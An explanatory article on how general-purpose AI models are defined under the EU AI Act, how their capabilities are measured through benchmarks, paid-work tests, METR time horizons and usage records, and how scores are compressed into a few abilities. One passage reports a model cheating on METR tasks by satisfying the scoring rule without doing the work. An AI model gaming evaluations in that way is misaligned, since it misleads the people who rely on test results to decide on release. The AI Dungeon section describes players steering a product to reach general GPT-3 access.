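# Assessing the capabilities of general-purpose AI models and deciding whether to release them

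## What does it mean to release a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose AI model, or foundation model, is a model trained on broad data that people other than its developer can use for many different tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. The same model can draft letters, translate, write software and answer questions about tax. Its developer did not build in each use separately and could not have listed them all beforehand, so it is hard to find out what the finished model can do and to decide who may use it and on what terms. Companies have publicly faced this decision since at least 2019, when OpenAI at first held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. Governments have since begun to write rules about such decisions.

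### How one model comes to do many jobs

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. To train a model, the developer feeds in a passage, and the function assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It then receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so the penalty is about 1.39 if p was 0.25 and about 0.69 if p was 0.5. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. This is called self-supervision, because the text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it.

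A model can learn translation and arithmetic without being trained specifically for either, because broad text contains many examples of both. It also contains computer code, recipes, court judgments and exam papers with answers, and the model lowers its average penalty by learning whatever regularities help with each. A user can then set a task by writing text whose likely continuation is the answer. For example, an English sentence followed by "In French:" works as a request for a translation. Image generators get their flexibility in a related way. Developers commonly add noise to captioned pictures and train the model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. The trained model can then turn pure noise and a new caption into a new picture.

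The simplest way to adapt a finished model is through the prompt, the text a user puts in, which may include a few worked examples. Even small changes of wording can matter. Researchers got better answers from large language models just by adding "Let's think step by step", and Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) cite this result in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* as a sign of how adaptable such models are. A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means changing its parameters by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Companies use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor, which might follow a question with more questions, into an assistant that answers it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) warned in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that letting many people fine-tune a model substantially widens what it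 can do and makes its behaviour harder to predict or constrain.

What a model can do also depends on the software around it. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, call a language model without a user interface an "inert matrix", since nobody can give it instructions. A model connected to web search can do tasks that it could not do before, and a calculator makes up for weak arithmetic. They suggest that policy-makers decide which of these additions a model gets when someone assesses it. That seems right, and it applies to anyone assessing a model, because the question of what it can do has no definite answer until someone specifies its tools.

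A spam filter, unlike a general-purpose model, does one task. Its developer trains it on messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and for any input it returns the estimated probability that the message is spam. It can fail by blocking good mail or by letting spam through, and the developer can measure both error rates on a sample of real mail before releasing it. Ganguli and colleagues point out that programs that accept any text and return any text have existed for decades. They see general-purpose models as new in how capable and how open-ended they are.

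### Capability, propensity and safeguard

A capability is something a model can do when someone makes a competent effort to get it to, using stated tools and resources. A propensity is what a model tends to do when left to act. A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use or behaviour without removing the underlying capability, such as a request filter or a limit on who gets an account.

A model can have a capability, a propensity or a safeguard without the other two. For example, a model that reliably breaks into a computer network when a skilled user directs it, but never tries unless asked and has no filter in front of it, has only the capability. A much weaker model might run as an agent, meaning that it takes a series of actions towards a goal. If somebody tells it to fetch a file and it starts guessing passwords at a login page, which nobody wanted, and every guess fails, it has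 the propensity without the capability. A shop's customer-service bot might have neither, but still sit behind a filter that blocks every message containing the word "hack". It has only the safeguard, which is a rather bad one because it also blocks messages from customers who have lost their accounts to a hacker.

The distinction matters most when interpreting test results. If the first model has a good filter in front of it, a tester who requests an attack gets a refusal. The tester learns something about the filter but nothing about whether the model could have carried out the attack. Anyone who bypasses the filter, or obtains the parameters and runs the model without it, has the whole capability.

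The distinction between propensities and safeguards is less clear. Training a model to decline harmful requests is a safeguard that works by changing the model's propensities, and further training can reverse that change.

### Release, and the case of AI Dungeon

Release, in the sense that matters here, is a change in who can use which abilities of a model under what conditions. It does not require a new model. A company that opens a model to fifty partner firms has released it to those firms. If it later connects the same model to a web browser, drops a filter, or publishes the parameters for download, it has made a further release each time, though the parameters are exactly what they were. (These forms of access differ a great deal in what they permit and in whether the developer can take them back.)

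The legal boundary is different. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is triggered by "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the Union for the first time. Under that definition, the later browser connection would not count as a second placing. In another respect, the legal definition is broader. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules says it covers access through a programming interface, downloads, cloud services and finished apps. It also covers internal use that is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. A company therefore cannot assume that a model it keeps in-house is out of scope, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

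The game AI Dungeon shows why it helps to consider which abilities a release gives to which users, and not only the product being offered. AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Its makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but Ganguli and colleagues report that players could steer the game to any topic with the right inputs, which gave them what the paper calls "general backdoor access to GPT-3". In 2020, OpenAI was admitting people to GPT-3 from a waiting list, which players of the game did not need to join.

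Fine-tuning had changed a propensity, since the model now tended to write about dragons and taverns, but had left most of its capability unchanged. The fantasy setting did not work as a safeguard, although it looked like a limit on use. So a studio that meant to release a story-teller had also released a general text generator, to a different set of people from those OpenAI had approved.

The evidence Ganguli and colleagues cite shows that people could reach GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, but not that they could reach "the full range" of its capabilities, the phrase they use. They did not test the game themselves. They cite a 2020 post by the game's creator, Nick Walton, who had noticed people using it to try out GPT-3. He called the game "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general" and said that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2, an older and smaller model, which suggests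 that players reached GPT-3 in a somewhat distorted form. GPT-3 is long out of date, and this example doesn't show how well today's products confine the models inside them. But a product that passes free text to a general model still exposes the model's other abilities unless something actively stops it.

### Why the European test counts computation

AI Dungeon is awkward for regulators because product law tends to start from a product's purpose. The 2023 paper by Uuk and colleagues describes purpose as one of the foundations of the draft AI Act, because a system with an identifiable fixed purpose can be classed as low-risk or high-risk on that basis. Unlike a spam filter, GPT-3 does not fit this scheme. AI Dungeon did have an intended purpose, but players found ways to use it for other things.

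Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" however it reaches the market, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The Act describes self-supervised training on a large amount of data as typical of these models. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 did not change the definition, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The definition matters because the Commission has had the power to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, a date highlighted for companies in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

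There is no agreed way to count distinct tasks. Uuk and colleagues reviewed lists that a regulator might use. BIG-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for language models, has 213 tasks. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has 300 "intermediate work activities" and a more detailed list of 19,500 task statements. The more detailed list counts "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as two tasks. One proposal they reviewed would have set the threshold at something like ten tasks from an official EU list, but no such list existed.

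Counting tasks also requires a pass mark for each one, because a crude autocomplete program can in principle finish any report, though badly. Once a regulator publishes a threshold, developers have a reason to stay just under it. There was already confusion while the Act was in draft. In a survey cited by the same paper, 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose and another 13% could not tell.

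The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) state that a precise list of capabilities and tasks is not feasible. They instead use training compute, which a company can work out from its own records, together with the kind of output a model produces. As a first indication, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission included the condition on outputs because models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which in its view no other kind of output allows so broadly. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

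Training compute has the convenience of folding a model's size and the amount of its data into one figure. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens, which fits the Commission's remark that the threshold is typical of billion-parameter models trained on a lot of data. GPT-3 had 175 times as many parameters and saw only about 300 billion tokens. Its total comes to roughly 3 × 10^23, so the model inside AI Dungeon would have been over the line as well.

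It would be a mistake to read 10^23 as the point where generality begins. The draft that went out for consultation used 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records in its comparison of the two versions. The European Commission explains in a footnote why it moved: the example models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not consider them representative of the models the Act should cover. That is a judgement about whom to regulate, and a reasonable one, but it says little about what a model at 10^22 can do. The line still takes in a large population. Around the time the guidelines appeared, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models at that level of compute, with another 126 possibly above it. (A line a hundred times higher, at 10^25, brings further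 duties for models that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk.)

The European Commission also uses compute to determine when an adapted model counts as a new one. It says that a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less, and a studio like AI Dungeon's would almost certainly stay below the threshold, however much its work changed what players could do.

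The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold and generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks. The proxy also becomes less accurate over time, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of compute thresholds to keep them effective.

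For the exceptions, someone still has to judge how wide a model's range is. Burden and colleagues propose testing four broad cognitive abilities instead of a long list of tasks, though they leave others to set the pass marks. They also observe that the meanings of "task" and "wide range" depend on each other. An assessor who requires competence in a few broad domains can reach the same verdict as one who requires it on many narrow problem types, provided each sets the required number to suit how broadly they define a task. The Commission has kept open the option of using benchmarks for this in future.

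## How can the range of a model's tasks be described?

There is no complete list of a general-purpose model's tasks, so any description of their range is based on a sample. Evaluators choose some tasks, score the model on them and hope the results carry over to the rest.

Pollsters rely on samples too, but they can draw names at random from a register of voters, which lets them calculate how far off the result is likely to be. If an assessor draws 240 tasks at random from some pool and a model passes half of them, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points. That margin covers only the chance variation in which tasks are drawn, and the choice of pool can matter far more. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71% on one sample of professional work and 2.5% on another. Assessors mostly draw on exam-style questions, paid work, tasks that people have timed, or records of what users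 ask for.

### Collections of test questions

Questions with known answers came first, because a computer can mark them and each one costs very little to run. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.6 cents for one question from the benchmark MMLU and $1.19 for one task from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to repair real software.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020. It has nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and many come from practice exams that were free online. Random guessing would score about 25%, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%.

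For BIG-bench (2022), some 450 researchers contributed tasks that they thought would be too hard for the models of the time, such as finding checkmate in one move or guessing a film from a string of emoji. The collection is broad but haphazard, because it reflects what several hundred people found interesting. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford were more systematic in HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022). They first laid out a grid of tasks, subject areas and languages, then picked 16 core scenarios and said which parts of the grid they had not covered. They ran 30 models through these scenarios and measured accuracy, robustness, toxicity and other properties. Before HELM, developers had tested a typical model on only 18% of these scenarios, so nobody could compare many of the models.

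Leading models have now saturated these benchmarks, meaning they score so high that the tests no longer tell them apart. By the end of 2024, the best models scored around 90% on MMLU, which left little room for improvement. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain errors, and they found errors in more than half of the virology questions they checked. BIG-bench remained difficult for even less time. Four months after it appeared, Suzgun and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex on 23 of its tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. With worked reasoning in the prompt, Codex beat that average on 17 of them.

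Newer tests also become saturated. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) cites a finding that half of all active benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. In the paper's own data, which end in March 2026, the top five coding models scored within 1.3 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Verified. Their scores on a test of graduate-level science differed by up to 9.1 points, so models that tie on a saturated test may not be equally able.

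Saturation is a particular problem for release decisions. When models failed most of a test, an assessor could argue from the failures that some dangerous job was beyond them, but a score of 95% doesn't support that argument. Replacement tests are expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a human specialist 32 hours. Timing two people on every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

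Even when a benchmark is unsaturated, its scores are hard to interpret as amounts of capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. For some jobs, such as making scientific breakthroughs, a model that succeeds occasionally is already transformative, and going from rare to frequent success matters less. For driving a car, nearly all the value comes from the last few points of reliability. An extra five points on a benchmark could therefore mean very little or a great deal, depending on the job.

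Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, arguing that no finite benchmark, however large, can stand for "general" ability. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. The rooms hold rather arbitrary groups of things, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Their examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tests, which researchers had come to treat as measures of general progress in vision and language. People had assembled both from the material and categories available to them. A high score therefore showed skill with that material, and nobody had defined the "general" ability it supposedly measured. Raji and colleagues did not object to benchmarks for specific, stated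 tasks.

A thousand voters can stand for a whole country because the pollster knows which country to sample, whereas "general ability" does not specify a population of tasks or how much each should count. A better answer to the objection is that scores on one set of tasks often predict scores on quite different ones. Song and colleagues picked 100 cheap questions from existing tests and used them to predict how 14 models would do on four benchmarks for agents, with an average error of under four percentage points. But this only shows that some benchmark scores predict others, and the objection still seems right when someone uses a benchmark score to make a claim about everything people might do with a model.

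### Samples of paid work

Samples of paid work meet part of this objection, because their makers say which population the tasks come from. For GDPval (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI took the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP and chose 44 occupations within them that are mostly digital and account for a lot of wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote up tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. There are 1,320 tasks, and a typical one takes an expert about seven hours. Other members of the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons.

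The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) a month later. It draws on the freelance market instead. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, and professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them for over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). An agent gets the client's brief and input files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with the paid professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

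The first scores were close to zero. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* lists 2.5% for the agent Manus, 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. On 240 projects, those percentages correspond to six, five and four successes, so only one project separated each system from the next. A test that is much too hard distinguishes poorly between systems, as a saturated test does.

GPT-5.2 does far better on GDPval than on the RLI. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that it matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives its automation rate on the RLI as 2.5%. The scoring rules probably explain little of this gap, because both figures count work that judges rated as equal to or better than a professional's. The kind of work explains more of it. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or a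 set of slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code. RLI projects more often involve 3D models, architecture, animation and audio, where a worker has to operate graphical software and check how the result looks or sounds. GDPval prompts also supply most of the context a professional would need, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI reduced that context.

Scores on both have risen quickly. OpenAI gave 83.0% on GDPval for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, which leaves limited room for improvement. On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, cites Anthropic's figures from November: Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the rate of Opus 5.5 (some 21.3%) and of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). Part of the rise up to Fable 5 came from better working conditions for the models. The Center for AI Safety now gives each agent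 up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises drafts as a demanding client would. It also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project, against $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more per token. (How much a weak set-up can hide is a large subject in itself.)

Both benchmarks still need human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models until its average matched the human average. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and models that struggle to use 3D software when doing the work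 also struggle to use it when judging.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of work, taking more than 6,000 tasks from the O*NET database and collecting over 60,000 ratings of AI output from experienced workers. They found that abilities mostly improve across many tasks at once and seldom jump on a narrow set. This is reassuring for anyone who tests a model on a sample of tasks, because its performance on a task outside the sample will often resemble its performance on similar tasks inside it. But they included only tasks that a language model can address through text, and so left out the kind of work on which the RLI scores were lowest.

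All of these tasks come with clear instructions, which much real work doesn't. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on GDPval and the RLI to correlate with real usefulness, but say that even high scores would not imply that a model could take over a whole profession. Their employer, Epoch AI, later tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, for which a model has to gather context itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. That figure includes credit for partly finished work, so it isn't comparable with an automation rate.

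### Task length

A percentage of tasks passed means little to someone who has not seen the tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure in more familiar units. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

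METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for short tasks to near 0 for long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t))),

where t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls off with each doubling of task length.

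Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A 1-hour task is two halvings below the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. Since e^(−1.2) is about 0.30, the predicted success rate is 1/1.30, or 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the predicted rate is 1/(1 + 3.32), or 23%. The same curve gives 80% at about 48 minutes and 99% at about 70 seconds, so the model's horizon depends on how reliable it needs to be. METR reports the 50% and 80% horizons, and explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a 99% figure would require many more very short tasks and that a few broken tasks could distort it.

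A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In the first results, GPT-2 from 2019 had a horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR then had trouble measuring newer models. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from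 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the suite nearly saturated. METR has since warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Only five of the 228 are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Cheating makes such estimates even less certain. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks by meeting the scoring rule without doing the work. According to Metavert, METR's result was about 11 hours if it counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it dropped them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

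METR released a new suite with much longer tasks in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. But METR had to estimate how long a person would take on most of the new suite's tasks.

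The trend looks like the most reliable part of METR's time horizon measure, and a single model's horizon is better read as a rough estimate than as an exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the scale itself. Across 26 AI systems, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although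 both are tenfold increases.

That holds only for the kind of work METR tests, which is mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR looked at other fields in 2025, it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics. The measure does not work for the RLI's mixture of freelance projects, because no S-curve in task length fits the results. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects got longer, since models can do some work in minutes that takes a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which can be quick for a professional.

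METR also cautions that its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to check. It adds that its human times are those of a capable newcomer, so a "two-hour task" might take much less time for someone who already knows the project. The November suite includes a few tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR placed Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

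The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies observed, which Faisal gives as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. METR's caveats give reason to expect some gap, because company staff know their own code and their tasks are messier. But a factor of 30 or 40 is too large for a horizon to serve as a forecast of what a model will do in an office.

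### Records of use

Developers can also look at what people ask models to do. For the Anthropic Economic Index, Handa and colleagues (2025) used Claude to match about four million conversations with Claude to the O*NET tasks they most resembled. Computing occupations accounted for 37% of the conversations. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the occupation's tasks.

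Chatterji and colleagues (2025) did something similar for OpenAI in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They used automated classifiers to label about 1.1 million messages so that no researcher had to read them. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Practical guidance, looking up information and writing made up nearly four-fifths of the total, and computer programming only 4.2%.

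Both companies' models could write code, write essays and give advice on recipes, so the difference between 37% and 4.2% mostly reflects who the customers were, and to some extent how each team defined its categories. A record of use describes people's habits at least as much as a model's abilities. It leaves out tasks that nobody has thought of trying and tasks that people tried once and gave up on. It also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers gave agents increasingly complex tasks over the year as the agents succeeded more often.

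A random sample of messages can also miss rare uses. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If one message in ten million served a particular harmful purpose, there would be 1,800 such messages a week, but a random sample of 1.1 million would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. A developer can search all its traffic for a use it already has in mind, but a sample of this size is unlikely to reveal such a rare use that the developer hasn't thought of.

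Records are more informative when they show whether the work succeeded. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference (running finished models), a difference that an overall average would have hidden. These rates are hard to compare with test results because users choose which tasks to hand over. In Anthropic's January 2026 report, in which Claude judged success, the success rate fell to one half at tasks of about 3.5 hours when software called the model directly, but only at about 19 hours in chat. People in a chat can split up a job, correct mistakes and avoid requests they expect to fail.

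### What each sample offers a release decision

| Method | What it samples | What it leaves out | What it can tell someone deciding on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions (MMLU, BIG-bench, HELM) | Questions with known answers that researchers could collect and mark cheaply | Long projects, work with tools, anything without an agreed answer | Whether a new model knows more than an older one in a given subject, until the test saturates |
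| Paid work (GDPval, Remote Labor Index) | Well-specified assignments from stated occupations or freelance trades | Unpaid and criminal uses, and work that depends on colleagues or long familiarity | Which lawful trades the model can already serve and how fast that is changing, but little about misuse |
| Task length (METR's time horizon) | Self-contained technical tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score | Most other fields, messy work, and tasks longer than those in the suite | Roughly how large a technical job the model might finish alone, and whether the trend is continuing |
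| Records of use (Anthropic Economic Index, OpenAI's ChatGPT study) | Requests that existing users chose to make | Untried and rare uses, and anything people do with a downloaded copy | What the same users will probably do with the next model, but nothing about abilities they have not tried |

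## Do a few underlying abilities explain the scores?

Much of the information in benchmark results is repetitive, because a model that does well on science questions usually does well at coding and mathematics too. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and near 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks from the same category and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

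When one column largely predicts another, a few numbers per model can replace most of the table. If a few abilities explain the scores, an assessor could measure those and predict the rest, which would be very useful to someone deciding whether to release a model.

### Principal components

The oldest way to compress such a table is principal component analysis. The analyst first rescales the tests so that each has an average of 0 and the same spread, then finds the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out as much as possible. This sum is the first component, and its share of the total variation shows how much of the table a single number per model can reproduce. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

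In the simplest case, every pair among k tests has the same correlation r. The first component then weights all the tests equally, and its share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

If every pair among ten tests has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 7.3/10, or 73%, of the variance in the standardized scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would explain 10%, the same share that any single test contributes.

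Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this for 77 language models and eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, the second gave extra weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. With these components, Ruan and colleagues could also predict GPT-4's performance on agent benchmarks using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

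Those models are long out of date, but newer tables of scores show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for its first factor and finds two more that are stronger than chance would produce.

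These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the table. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. A table that includes both GPT-2 and GPT-5 will show a strong general factor, because performance on nearly every task improved in between. This also makes it hard to compare models with people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variation in human test batteries, but human samples are not made up of successive generations that engineers have each tried to improve.

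Krakauer therefore split the models by release date and analyzed the same four tests in each period. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. But the later group contained only four models, too few to confirm a second factor statistically. Some of the tests were also close to saturation by then. When every model scores near the top, the remaining differences are partly noise, which lowers the correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

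### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis works best on a full table, and most benchmark tables are mostly empty because few models take both the old tests and the new ones. Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, copes better with gaps. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

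This is the same kind of S-curve that METR fits to task length, so a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope again sets how steep the curve is. In an exam, the formula gives the chance that a student answers one question correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies it to average scores on whole benchmarks, because results for single questions are often unavailable.

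Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so only about a fifth of the table was full. They adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula reproduced the known scores as closely as possible. Because only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, the zero point and unit size are arbitrary. They set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

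On this scale, GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The table shows the formula's predictions for both on WinoGrande and on a harder, made-up test.

| | WinoGrande (difficulty 0, slope 1) | Harder test (difficulty 2.5, slope 3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (ability 1.60) | 83% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (ability 2.65) | 93% | 61% |

For GPT-5 on the harder test, the exponent is −3 × (2.65 − 2.5) = −0.45. Since e^(−0.45) is about 0.64, the expected score is 1/1.64, or 61%. The gap in ability between the two models is 1.05 in both columns, but their expected scores differ by 10 points on the easy test and 55 on the hard one.

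The formula can also estimate a model's ability from its score. Suppose a third model has taken only the harder test and scored 40%. Its ability must be about 2.36, so it should score about 91% on WinoGrande. The method can therefore compare models that have no test in common, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. It rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The scale is arbitrary, but when the index began, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Small differences are not reliable. For example, OpenAI's o1 has 142.7 (90% confidence interval 140.9 to 143.7) and the first Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These intervals overlap, so the order of the two models is uncertain.

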